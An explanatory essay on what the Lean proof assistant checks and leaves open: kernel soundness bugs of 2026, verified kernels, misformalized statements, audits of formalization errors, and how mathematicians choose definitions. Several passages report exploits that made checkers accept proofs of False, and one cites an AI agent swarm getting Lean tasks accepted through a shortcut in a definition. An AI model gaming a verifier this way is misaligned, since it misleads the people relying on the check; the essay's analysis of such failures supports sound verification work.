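# What proof assistants cannot verify in mathematical research

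## What does a proof assistant check, and what does it leave open?

A proof assistant is a computer program that checks each step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. Lean is the one mathematicians use most. Leonardo de Moura developed its first version at Microsoft in 2013 as a tool for proving computer code correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). Its users have since built Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that human reviewers vet. In March 2026 it held more than 120,000 definitions and about 250,000 theorems, according to Quanta Magazine's *In Math, Rigor Is Vital* (2026). When Lean accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms. Lean does not check whether the theorem was worth proving, whether anybody had proved it before or whether anybody understands it, so mathematicians answer those questions by other means.

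A definition fixes the meaning of a term. For example, a prime number is a whole number greater than 1 whose only divisors are 1 and itself. A statement is a claim that is either true or false, such as "there are infinitely many primes". An axiom is a statement that mathematicians accept without proof as a starting point. A proof is a chain of deductions that leads to a statement from axioms, definitions and earlier results, and a statement with a proof is a theorem. A conjecture is a precise statement that someone has proposed but nobody has proved or refuted. For example, the Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd.

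A formal proof includes every step, even those that a journal proof leaves for an expert reader to supply. Thomas Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines it as a proof checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. A person could in theory do this checking by hand, but there are so many steps that in practice it requires a computer.

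### From a definition to an accepted proof

The developers of Lean display a short example on the Lean website, a proof that for every number n there is a prime larger than n. With one variable renamed, the definition of a prime and the main statement look like this:

```
def IsPrime (n : Nat) := 1 < n ∧ ∀ d, 1 < d → d < n → ¬ d ∣ n

theorem InfinitudeOfPrimes : ∀ n, ∃ p > n, IsPrime p
```

Here ∧ means "and", ∀ "for every", ∃ "there exists", → "implies", ¬ "not", and d ∣ n means d divides n with no remainder. So n is prime if it is greater than 1 and no number strictly between 1 and n divides it.

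Lean processes the definition first. A component called the elaborator makes the expression fully explicit by filling in what the notation leaves implicit, for example that d ranges over the natural numbers. The kernel, the small part of the program that does the final checking, confirms that the expression is well formed, and Lean stores it under the name `IsPrime`. Lean doesn't check the definition any further. If the programmer had left out the condition 1 < n, 0 and 1 would have counted as primes, and Lean would still have stored the definition.

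Every expression in Lean has a type. The number 7, for example, has the type `Nat`, for natural number. A statement is also a type, and its proofs are the objects of that type. Proving that every natural number n has a larger prime therefore means building, roughly, a function that takes any n and returns a number p, a proof that p is greater than n, and a proof that p is prime.

The proof that some prime is larger than n is close to Euclid's. It uses the number n! + 1, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. An earlier theorem in the same file shows that every number above 1 has a prime factor, so some prime p divides n! + 1. If p were n or smaller, it would also divide n!, and so it would divide the difference between the two numbers, which is 1. No prime divides 1, so p is larger than n. For n = 5, n! + 1 is 121, whose only prime factor is 11.

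The user writes only an outline of the proof, and *tactics*, which are programs that search for routine steps, fill in the rest. The result is a complete formal object called the proof term. The kernel checks the finished term, so a bug in a tactic cannot make a false theorem pass, as the Lean developers point out in their manual. A course at MIT (2026) teaches the same point by analogy with cryptography, where a prover hands over a certificate and a verifier checks it. The check is the same whether a person, a tactic or an AI system found the proof term.

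The kernel computes the type of the term and compares it with the statement. Its core operations, according to the guide *Type Checking in Lean 4*, are inferring types, simplifying expressions and deciding when two expressions are equal by definition. Suppose the author had forgotten to show that n! + 1 is greater than 1. The theorem about prime factors requires that fact, so without it the term would not have the right type and the kernel would reject it. The statement may still be true, since a rejection shows only that this particular term fails.

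### What acceptance guarantees

A blue double check mark beside a theorem in Lean's editor means, according to Lean's reference manual, that the kernel has accepted a proof that follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. The axioms need checking because any author can declare a new one. An author can also write `sorry` in place of a proof, and Lean then treats the gap as an axiom. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including any gaps left by `sorry`. The list should contain no axioms beyond the three standard ones, which are in essence that statements implying each other are equal, that one can pick an element from any non-empty collection, and that equivalent objects become equal once they are grouped into classes.

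A proof assistant can display check marks beside an invalid proof. In September 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits showed a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with check marks beside it in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. The fault was in a low-level function for cutting up strings of text, outside the kernel.

For proofs from a source nobody has vetted, the Lean developers recommend a stricter procedure, and they put unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately deceptive ones. Someone writes the intended statement in a separate, trusted file. A tool named comparator then builds the submitted proof in isolation, confirms that it proves exactly that statement, and has the kernel or independent checkers go through the proof again. Some assumptions survive even this:

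- Lean's logic is consistent.
- Comparator and the isolated environment it uses both work.
- No single bug affects all the checkers at once.
- The statement in the trusted file means what its readers take it to mean.

Engineers can work on everything in that list except the meaning of the statement, and in the summer of 2026 they had to.

### The kernel bugs of 2026 and the verified kernels

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel had failed to check certain arguments in a complicated kind of type definition. A proof term with a meaningless argument in that position could yield a proof of `False`, the statement that is never true. Every other statement follows from `False`, so the bug could have been used to "prove"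 anything. Ordinary Lean code could not trigger it, because an earlier stage of the program catches the bad argument, so someone had to write a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a minimal example on 28 July, and the developers pushed a fix an hour after his report.

The stricter procedure would not have helped, because the bug worked even against comparator, according to the Lean release notes of 28 July 2026. Kumar's file had also passed nanoda, an independent checker written in a different programming language. Nanoda had an unrelated bug, fixed only a week earlier, and the false proof exploited both bugs. Lawrence Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, saw the episode as a reason not to store proof terms for outside checkers. He knew of no case in which such a checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed.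 De Moura drew the opposite conclusion, because the false proof had needed distinct bugs in two programs.

Better evidence on this dispute came the following month, when Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, using the company's internal AI models, reported three more routes to a proof of `False`. According to the Lean release notes of 21 August 2026, nanoda caught both exploits of one bug and was unaffected by another, a memory fault, but accepted the bogus proof that came from the third. Independent checkers therefore do catch kernel errors, but a single extra checker is weak protection. According to the Lean release notes of 14 September 2026, all three routes required deliberately constructed input. They therefore threatened people who check strangers' proofs much more than people who write their own.

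Joachim Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that he has yet to see an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without an explicit request. But AI had become very good at finding such bugs, and he concluded that the real remedy was a checker that was itself proved reliable. Under his supervision, Anthropic's Claude models wrote such a checker, con-leche, and proved it consistent. The proof shows that any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts can be interpreted as facts about sets. `False` cannot be interpreted this way, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of it.

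Two assumptions remain. One is that the software that turns con-leche into a running program has no relevant fault. To guard against that, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the language Rust and to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. The same fault is unlikely to occur in both languages. The other assumption is that set theory is consistent. This has no complete remedy, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. The verification is also partly circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. Lean has included both checkers since October 2026, as de Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. He expected a third verified kernel, lean4lean, within months. Carneiro (2024) had introduced it in *Lean4Lean* as a checker written in Lean itself.

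The new checkers were soon used on a large proof. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the primes are distributed. He had made the proof with Claude, in 17 million lines of Lean. Andrew Sutherland reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems used only the three standard axioms. Con-leche accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

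They followed four tests from mathematician Kevin Buzzard's post on his blog Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026): whether the formal statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid without relying on a kernel bug. Software handles all but the first test, which required little human work. Mathlib states the Riemann hypothesis in a single line, which says that every zero of the Riemann zeta function, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part 1/2. Experts had to check that line and the definitions it depends on, but not the other 17 million lines.

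### Correctness becomes the cheaper part

In March 2026 formalization, the translation of ordinary mathematics into a proof assistant's language, still usually took months, and Quanta Magazine described Buzzard as a year into formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem. By October Anthropic had a Lean proof of the theorem more than 13 million lines long, about five times the size of Mathlib by de Moura's figures. AI systems now prove major open problems and often supply the Lean code too. In September OpenAI supplied Lean code for its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. In October it released 722 mathematics papers, around 45 percent of them with some Lean code, according to Xena. It has since retracted three of the papers, none with Lean code, because of a sign error. Checking still takes some effort, and Buzzard noted in November that many of the Lean proofs in that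 release had not yet gone through his tests systematically.

Mathematicians have always wanted more from a paper than correctness. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, a former journal editor, told the Simons Foundation for *From Trust to Verification* that a journal wants to know whether the mathematics is correct and whether it is interesting, and that Lean has no bearing on the second question. Lean will certify even a trivial fact, such as 17 plus 18 equals 35. The philosophical paper *Epistemic Value of Proof* goes further, claiming that producing correct proofs is not in itself a contribution to mathematics. That conclusion depends on the paper's account of what proofs are for, which not every mathematician would share. Hales cares about the consistency of mathematics and its reliability as a support for science, and someone with those priorities has reason to value a checked proof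 before anyone has understood it.

### What the kernel settles, what other tests can show, and what rests on judgment

The questions one can ask about a piece of mathematics fall into three classes, and the theorem about primes has examples of each.

The kernel settles whether a given proof term establishes a given formal statement from the axioms.

Other questions have factual answers that people can look for by other means. To check whether `IsPrime` picks out the numbers that mathematicians call prime, one can read the definition carefully and try it on 2, 7 and 9. Such checks can expose misformalization, where a formal statement differs in meaning from the intended one. To find out whether anybody had already proved that there are infinitely many primes, one can search the literature, which leads back to Euclid. These methods can fail. For example, a search may miss an old paper that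 uses unfamiliar terminology.

The remaining questions require judgment. Neither Lean nor a library catalogue can determine whether primes deserve their own name, or whether their infinitude is a deep fact or a curiosity. Evidence still helps, and a mathematician can defend the concept of a prime by pointing to the many theorems that use it. But there is no agreed procedure for reaching a verdict from such evidence, and competent people can weigh it differently.

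Four activities in mathematical research lie mostly outside the kernel's reach. Each mixes questions that people can test with questions they have to judge.

| Activity | What tests can show | What rests on judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing definitions | Whether a definition fits the known examples, and how many later theorems use it | Whether it captures the right concept |
| Choosing conjectures | Whether the claim holds in every case anyone has computed | Whether it deserves years of work |
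| Assessing novelty and significance | Whether the result, or an obvious equivalent, is already in the literature | How much the result matters |
| Building understanding | Whether a person can explain the argument, adapt it and extend it | Which of two correct proofs explains more |

Mathematicians can know that a result is important and true well before they understand its proof. They had agreed for generations that the Riemann hypothesis mattered, and within a day of Alpöge's release they knew that it was true. But *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) noted that he had published no human-readable paper, and the Lean and Mathlib communities ended their certification by looking forward to explaining the new ideas in the proof.

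## Can a verified proof establish the wrong statement?

Lean can accept a correct proof of a statement the author didn't mean to prove. Its kernel checks a proof term against a formal statement, both of which are code. The kernel can't access the intended meaning, which is in an English sentence or the author's head. Comparator, the stricter tool for proofs from unvetted sources, doesn't solve this problem because it compares one formal statement with another.

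For this reason Kevin Buzzard's first test of a Lean proof is whether the formal statement matches the informal one. On Xena he illustrates the test with an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem. Slightly rearranged, it looks like this:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → ∀ a b c : ℕ, a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In words, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c. This statement resembles Fermat's claim but is false, because Lean's natural numbers, written ℕ, include 0. If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, both sides equal 0. The code still compiles, but that means only that it is well formed. Requiring a, b and c to be greater than 0 repairs the statement.

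Anyone who tried to prove this version would eventually notice the mistake, since a false statement has no proof. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous, because Lean accepts the proof and nothing in its output looks unusual.

### How statements go wrong

Many misformalizations come from conventions that differ from those used on paper. Lean usually assigns a value to expressions that a mathematician would call undefined. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) gives several examples: dividing by zero gives 0, the square root of −1 is 0, and 2 − 3 is 0 when the numbers are natural numbers. A statement that doesn't exclude such cases may be false, or true only because of these conventions.

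A faulty definition can also make a statement trivially true. *A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation* (Miller, 2026) describes an example from kinetic theory, the study of the collective motion of very many particles. Miller directed an AI system that wrote the Lean code, including a definition of "weak solutions" of an equation. A weak solution must satisfy a certain identity for every function in a test class, which should contain all smooth functions that vanish outside a bounded region. The code expressed smoothness with a symbol whose meaning had changed earlier in Mathlib's history. The symbol now required the functions to be real-analytic, a stricter condition. The only real-analytic function that vanishes outside a bounded region is zero everywhere, so the test class contained only the zero function. Every candidate solution therefore satisfied the identity,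 and a key statement held trivially.

Lean accepted all of this. Miller found the problem by reading the definition and running a thirty-second check, then corrected the code in twelve places. Listing the axioms would not have exposed it, because that list shows what a proof assumes, not what its statement means. Shortcuts of this kind can be common in unsupervised work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites a project in which a swarm of AI agents got 34 of 71 Lean tasks accepted through a shortcut in a definition.

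Sometimes the error in a statement predates the Lean code. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems. Number 124 is about writing whole numbers as sums of powers of given bases. In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved it in Lean within hours. Nguyễn (2025) asked on the Lean community's chat forum, in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, whether this was a big deal. Buzzard replied that someone who knew the problem should first confirm that the formal statement was correct.

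Aristotle had solved an easier problem than the intended one. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao's explanation that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, without which the problem follows from a known result called Brown's criterion. Ammanamanchi and colleagues class the case as a misformalization, but the main error was in Erdős's own statement. The formal statement came from Formal Conjectures, a Google DeepMind repository of mathematical problems stated in Lean. According to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper that describes the repository, the formal statement also contained an unintended extra hypothesis, but Aristotle's proof did not use it.

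A simpler mismatch arises when the code leaves out the main theorem. OpenAI's October release included 290 theorems with Lean code. Buzzard reports that for around 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main result. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard calls the corollary an impressive achievement. Still, a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily believe that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

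### How often it happens

Several audits from 2026 measured the problem. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) studied AI translations of statements from university textbooks. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka et al., 2026) checked statements that experts had formalised by hand, each the main result of a paper in a leading journal. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that checks students' proofs by translating them into Lean one step at a time. The other two audits in the table looked at benchmarks, the collections of formal problems that developers use to measure AI systems.

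| Audit | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 227 textbook statements, translated by an agent built on GPT-5.2 | Two AI judges, then three human reviewers for every translation the judges rejected | At least 54 compiled but were wrong (24%) |
| Browning and colleagues | 50 research theorems, formalized and reviewed by hand | Three rounds of AI audit, with humans checking the findings | 11 had mistakes (22%) |
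| *Formal Conjectures* | 100 statements from its benchmark of solved problems | Past corrections, plus manual and AI-assisted checks | At least 14 were unfaithful |
| *LeanSide* | 1,155 steps from students' proofs | Judgment by a group of experts | 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect steps were unfaithful |
| Ammanamanchi and colleagues | About 10,000 problems in 13 versions of five benchmarks | Automatic checkers | 4,833 warnings, 398 of them certified defects |

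The last row does not give an error rate, because the same problem can appear in several versions of a benchmark and half of the certified defects are axioms in a single benchmark.

In the textbook study, Lean accepted 198 of the agent's translations, so more than a quarter of the accepted ones were wrong. Part of the reason is that the agent revised each draft in response to Lean's error messages until the draft compiled, and a revision that fixes an error can change the statement's meaning. Across the tool settings that Zhang and colleagues compared, this feedback raised the share of statements that compiled by 49 percentage points, but the AI judges rejected the translations that made up 22 of those points.

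The same mechanism explains why the system mistranslated incorrect steps in students' proofs about ten times as often as correct ones. When a student's mistake kept a step from compiling, the repair loop tended to correct the mistake, despite an instruction to preserve it. This is a problem for a checker, which is meant to find incorrect steps.

Newer models make far fewer mistakes on textbook material. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 without tools. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, accepted each model's translations for 83 percent of the statements, compared with 21 percent for its own translations made without tools. A closer review of the rejected translations found one real error by GPT-6 Astra and three by Opus 5.5, or 0.5 and 1.4 percent of the translations that compiled. The true rates may be higher because nobody reviewed the accepted translations, Opus 5.5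 helped review its own work, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training.

Research mathematics is harder to state. A team of experienced formalizers took ten months to state the 50 theorems from the *Annals*, even though they chose mostly the easiest to state from 207 papers. They reviewed every statement in depth, but the AI audit still found mistakes in 11. For seven other papers, it found that the published theorem was false as printed because the paper left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. One of these theorems gives an upper bound that contains the logarithm of a whole number ℓ. When ℓ is 1, the logarithm makes the bound 0, but the quantity it should limit is greater than 0. The theorem needs ℓ to be at least 2, which experts would take for granted. The team fixed all the problems before releasing the statements, and as of October 2026 nobody had found another.

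*Formal Conjectures* sorts 291 corrected misformalizations by cause. In 48 percent, the formalizer misrepresented the source, for example by dropping a hypothesis or confusing "for every" with "there exists". Another 35 percent came from subtleties in how Lean represents numbers and operations. In 8 percent, the source left a convention unstated, and in about 5 percent, the source was wrong.

These defects can make an AI system look better or worse than it is. *Discover and Prove* (2026) lists three recurring faults in benchmarks, all of which help the system: the statement gives away the answer, is weaker than the original problem, or adds a premise that human contestants don't get. By contrast, Ammanamanchi and colleagues picked 20 problems that were impossible to prove as written. Two AI provers solved none of them, but after corrections, one solved three and the other solved two.

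### What each check can miss

The obvious check is for someone to read the formal statement. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that this is usually much less work than checking the proof, as it was for the Riemann hypothesis, whose definitions were already in Mathlib.

Checking that a formal statement says what was intended becomes a large job when Mathlib lacks the concepts. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize problems, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom Math has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, including those of the 26 sporadic groups, which fit none of the infinite families on the list. Buzzard wrote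 in November 2026 that he had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue in *The Industrialization of Noise* that this difficulty is fatal, because for interesting theorems the work of refining definitions never ends. Their example is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, which says that the number of corners, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, is 2. It holds for the solids Euler had in mind, but the result is 0 for a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a hollow inside. Mathematicians needed another century to say precisely which solids the formula covers. But they were still looking for the right concept, and translating a settled concept into Lean is a more limited task. The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was certified quickly, which counts against the general claim. The objection is stronger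 against the classification of finite simple groups, as long as nobody has read the definitions.

Careful readers also disagree about whether a formal statement matches the original. One textbook exercise in the study by Zhang and colleagues says that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The exercise assumes that the matrices have inverses, but Mathlib assigns the inverse 0 to a matrix that has none. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the Lean version but does not contain the identity. Three reviewers graded this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10. Pairs of reviewers agreed on 76 to 91 percent of a random sample of another system's translations.

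AI reviewers are cheap, and they caught errors in the *Annals* statements that experts had overlooked. Their weakness is false alarms. In a test by Ammanamanchi and colleagues on 92 problems, GPT-5.2 found 91 percent of the known errors, but only 24 percent of its error reports were right. False alarms also take up a larger share of the reports as translations improve. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10 percent of faithful statements and wrongly accepts 10 percent of unfaithful ones:

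- If 300 of 1,000 statements are wrong, the judge rejects 270 of those and 70 of the 700 good ones. About 79 percent of its rejections are real errors.
- If only 10 of 1,000 are wrong, it rejects 9 of those and 99 of the 990 good ones. About 8 percent of its rejections are real errors.

The results for the two newest models fit this pattern. The judge rejected 54 of their translations, and the later review found real errors in only 4.

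Test lemmas are easy facts that should follow from a definition, and people prove them to check it. Formal Conjectures has 2,144 test statements, nearly all with proofs. Under one of its early definitions, a polynomial had odd coefficients if every coefficient was odd. In Lean a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, and those beyond its highest power are 0, which is even, so no polynomial could satisfy the definition. Trying to prove that 1 + x has odd coefficients would have exposed the mistake, just as trying to prove that the test class contains a nonzero function would have exposed Miller's. But a test covers only the cases that someone thought of, and a person who misunderstands a concept may write tests with the same misunderstanding.

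Another check is to take two formulations and prove that each implies the other. Any two provable statements trivially imply each other, because each can be proved without using the other, so Zhang and colleagues required each proof to use the statement it started from. They tried the method on 183 pairs in which a human expert had confirmed one translation and the AI judges had accepted the other. An automatic search proved 113 pairs equivalent (62 percent) and left the other 70 undecided. An undecided pair may still be equivalent, and even a proven equivalence does not show that the statements are right, since both may contain the same mistake.

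The last safeguard is to use a statement that other people fixed before the proof existed, so that nobody can adjust it, by accident or on purpose, to suit the proof. The Riemann hypothesis proof used the statement already in Mathlib. OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations used the version in Formal Conjectures, with changes only to matters such as notation and imports. Lean also hosts a public leaderboard whose organizers review each problem in advance and check submitted proofs with comparator. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, argues that choosing the formal statement is now the real review, which seems right for famous problems like these.

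This safeguard fails if the statement itself is wrong. The 14 unfaithful statements in the table all came from a fixed benchmark, and the statement of Erdős problem 124 had also been posted in advance. A change in Mathlib can also alter the meaning of a statement that nobody has edited. Most new theorems have no earlier formal statement to prove. Browning and colleagues left 157 of their 207 papers unformalized, and they found that Mathlib often lacks what is needed even to state the theorems of whole areas, such as symplectic geometry.

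### Is a successful proof evidence that the statement is right?

Buzzard thinks that by far the strongest evidence that the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups is correct is that Axiom Math's system proved it. This reasoning holds up to a point, though it may seem circular. In essence, the theorem is that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If the definition of one sporadic group mistakenly described some other group, the real one would be missing from the list, the formal statement would be false, and no proof could exist. Most random slips in the thousands of lines of intricate definitions would probably also make the statement false.

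A proof gives much less protection against mistakes that make a theorem easier. If one entry on the list were defined so loosely that every simple group matched it, the statement would have a short proof. The same would be true if the definition of "simple" excluded the difficult cases. The *Formal Conjectures* audit of 100 statements gives a rough idea of how common each kind of mistake is. Of the 14 unfaithful statements, four were impossible to prove, so a proof would have ruled out those mistakes. Three were weaker than intended, and seven had shifted in meaning but were still valid problems, at least as hard as the originals. A proof of any of these ten would have looked like a success.

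Confidence that a verified proof establishes the intended theorem also depends on what mathematicians expected. If they already know that the theorem is true and roughly how hard it is to prove, a proof of about that difficulty is reassuring. An unexpectedly easy proof of an open problem is a warning that the statement may be misformalized. Problem 124, for example, was solved within hours. DeepMind's provers regularly attempt to prove or disprove the statements in Formal Conjectures, and most of their successes turn out, on inspection, to be due to misformalizations.

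It is useful to know both that a statement has a proof and that it resists easy ones. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of research problems, combines these two kinds of evidence. Automated probes failed to prove or refute any of its 200 benchmark statements, so the statements are less likely to be trivially true or false. The statements of 50 problems with known solutions also have full Lean proofs. Reviewers still noted minor issues in 61 of the 200 statements.

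Mathematicians had long expected the Riemann hypothesis to be true and very hard to prove. Fukui reports that within a week of the proof's release, others had made it about 150 times shorter, but it was still 112,827 lines long. If a faulty definition had made the formal statement trivial, a few lines would probably have been enough to prove it.

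## What makes one definition better than another?

A formal definition can match its author's intention exactly and still be poor. This differs from misformalization, where the code doesn't match the intention. Lean's kernel often accepts two exact, consistent definitions of the same word, and mathematicians have to decide which to use. The computer scientist Richard Lipton wrote in *Definitions Definitions Do We Need Them* (2010) that a definition, unlike a proof, cannot be "wrong", although it can be "silly". Lean would accept a definition of a "prome" as a number that is either prime or equal to 10, and it would check theorems about promes, but nobody has a reason to prove any.

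### Two definitions of a prime number

The definition `IsPrime` from the Lean website is the one children learn at school, in terms of a number's own divisors. A rival definition concerns products instead:

```
def IsPrime' (n : Nat) := 1 < n ∧ ∀ b c, n ∣ b * c → n ∣ b ∨ n ∣ c
```

The symbol ∨ means "or". Under this product definition, n is prime if it is greater than 1 and, whenever it divides a product, it divides at least one of the factors. The number 7 satisfies this definition, but 6 does not, because it divides 4 × 9 = 36 without dividing 4 or 9. The school definition and the product definition give the same primes among the natural numbers, so the choice between them looks like a matter of taste.

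In larger number systems they come apart. The philosopher Jamie Tappenden, in *Mathematical Concepts and Definitions*, uses the numbers of the form a + b√−5, where a and b are whole numbers (positive, negative or zero). In this system 6 has two factorizations:

6 = 2 × 3 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5)

We can show that 2 cannot be factored further by defining the size of a + b√−5 as a² + 5b². The size of a product is the product of the sizes, and only 1 and −1 have size 1. Since 2 has size 4, factoring it without using 1 or −1 would require two factors of size 2. But a² + 5b² is never 2, so 2 is prime by the school definition. It is not prime by the product definition, because it divides 6, the product of 1 + √−5 and 1 − √−5, but divides neither factor. Half of 1 ± √−5 is ½ ± ½√−5, and ½ is not a whole number.

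Lean can check every step of that argument, but it cannot check which property should be called "prime". Number theorists use "prime" for the product property and call a number that cannot be factored further *irreducible*. According to Tappenden, they do so because the most significant facts about primes turned out to depend on the product property.

One such fact is that a whole number breaks up into primes in only one way. If a number has two factorizations, any prime p in the first divides the product of the second. By the product property, p then divides one of the primes in the second, and therefore equals it. Cancelling p from both sides and repeating until nothing is left shows that the two factorizations contain the same primes. This argument fails for the numbers a + b√−5 because they lack the product property. The conclusion is false there too, since 6 has two different factorizations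 into irreducibles, 2 · 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5).

In the nineteenth century Richard Dedekind restored unique factorization by factoring certain collections of numbers, which he called ideals. An ideal is closed under addition and under multiplication by any number in the system. The multiples of 2 form an ideal, and so does the collection P of all numbers a + b√−5 in which a and b are both even or both odd, although P does not consist of the multiples of any single number. Multiplying P by itself gives exactly the multiples of 2, so 2 behaves like the square of a factor that the number system lacks. The multiples of 3 similarly split into two ideals, Q and Q′. The multiples of 1 + √−5 form P × Q, and those of 1 − √−5 form P × Q′, so both factorizations of 6 become P × P × Q × Q′. Mathematicians define a prime ideal by the product property: if a product belongs to the ideal, so does one of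 its factors.

These theorems are strong reasons for the choice, but they do not make it necessary. Someone who cared only about which numbers can be factored could have kept the old meaning, and Tappenden limits his verdict to algebraic number theory. Mathlib keeps both concepts. It defines a prime natural number as an irreducible one, uses the product definition for number systems in general, and includes a theorem that the two definitions are equivalent for natural numbers.

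Even the exclusion of 1 from the primes has competing justifications. The usual one is convenience. If 1 were prime, 6 could be factored into primes as 2 × 3, 1 × 2 × 3 or 1 × 1 × 2 × 3, and the theorem on unique factorization would need an extra clause. An algebraic number theorist told Tappenden that this reason was not very compelling, and that modern algebra had shown numbers with an inverse in the number system, such as 1 and −1, to be a different kind of thing from primes.

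### Euler's formula and its counterexamples

Mathematicians had two exact definitions of primes to compare, but they began with none for polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. Euclid defined the cube and the pyramid but never the general term, and people recognized a polyhedron when they saw one. Leonhard Euler's 1750 formula for polyhedra is V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

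Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, retold the formula's later history as a conversation in an imaginary classroom, with the real events in the footnotes. The teacher begins with a proof based on one that Augustin-Louis Cauchy published in the 1810s:

1. Imagine that the solid is hollow, with a rubber skin. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. F has dropped by 1, so V − E + F should now be 1.
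2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same.
3. Remove the triangles one at a time, starting from the outside. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one corner and one face. The total again stays the same.
4. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, as expected.

The pupils then produce solids for which the formula fails.

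| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| L-shaped block | 12 | 18 | 8 | 2 |
| Square picture frame with mitred corners | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| Cube with a cubical hole inside it | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Two tetrahedra joined at one corner | 7 | 12 | 8 | 3 |
| "Urchin" with 12 star-shaped faces | 12 | 30 | 12 | −6 |

The proof fails at its first step for the picture frame, because a frame with one face removed cannot be stretched flat. It also fails for the hollow cube, which has two separate surfaces, so removing a face from one leaves the other intact. Simon Lhuilier published both examples in 1812–13. He got the idea for the hollow cube from a friend's mineral collection, where he had seen crystals enclosed in other crystals. DeMillo and Lipton point out that the relevant concepts of topology did not exist in 1750, so Euler could hardly have excluded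 such solids in advance.

Lakatos has his pupils try the responses that mathematicians actually gave. One pupil gives up the formula as false. Another defends it by *monster-barring*, redefining "polyhedron" to exclude each new counterexample. To exclude the hollow cube, he declares that a polyhedron is a surface and not a solid, which makes the hollow cube two polyhedra. To exclude the joined tetrahedra, he adds that there must be a path between any two faces that doesn't pass through a corner. A classmate asks sarcastically why he doesn't define a polyhedron as a figure for which V − E + F = 2. Richard Baltzer came close to proposing this seriously in 1860. Lean would accept that definition and a one-line proof of Euler's formula, but nobody would learn anything about solids from it.

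A more modest policy, *exception-barring*, accepts the counterexamples as genuine polyhedra and restricts the theorem to exclude them. The pupil who defends it in *Proofs and Refutations (II)* first excludes polyhedra with cavities and tunnels, then also has to exclude those with "multiple structure" when the teacher reminds him of the joined tetrahedra. Lhuilier's list of exceptions had missed these, and Johann Hessel noticed the omission only twenty years later. The pupil then retreats to convex polyhedra, those with no dents or holes. This is safer but excludes too much, since the L-shaped block obeys the formula but is not convex.

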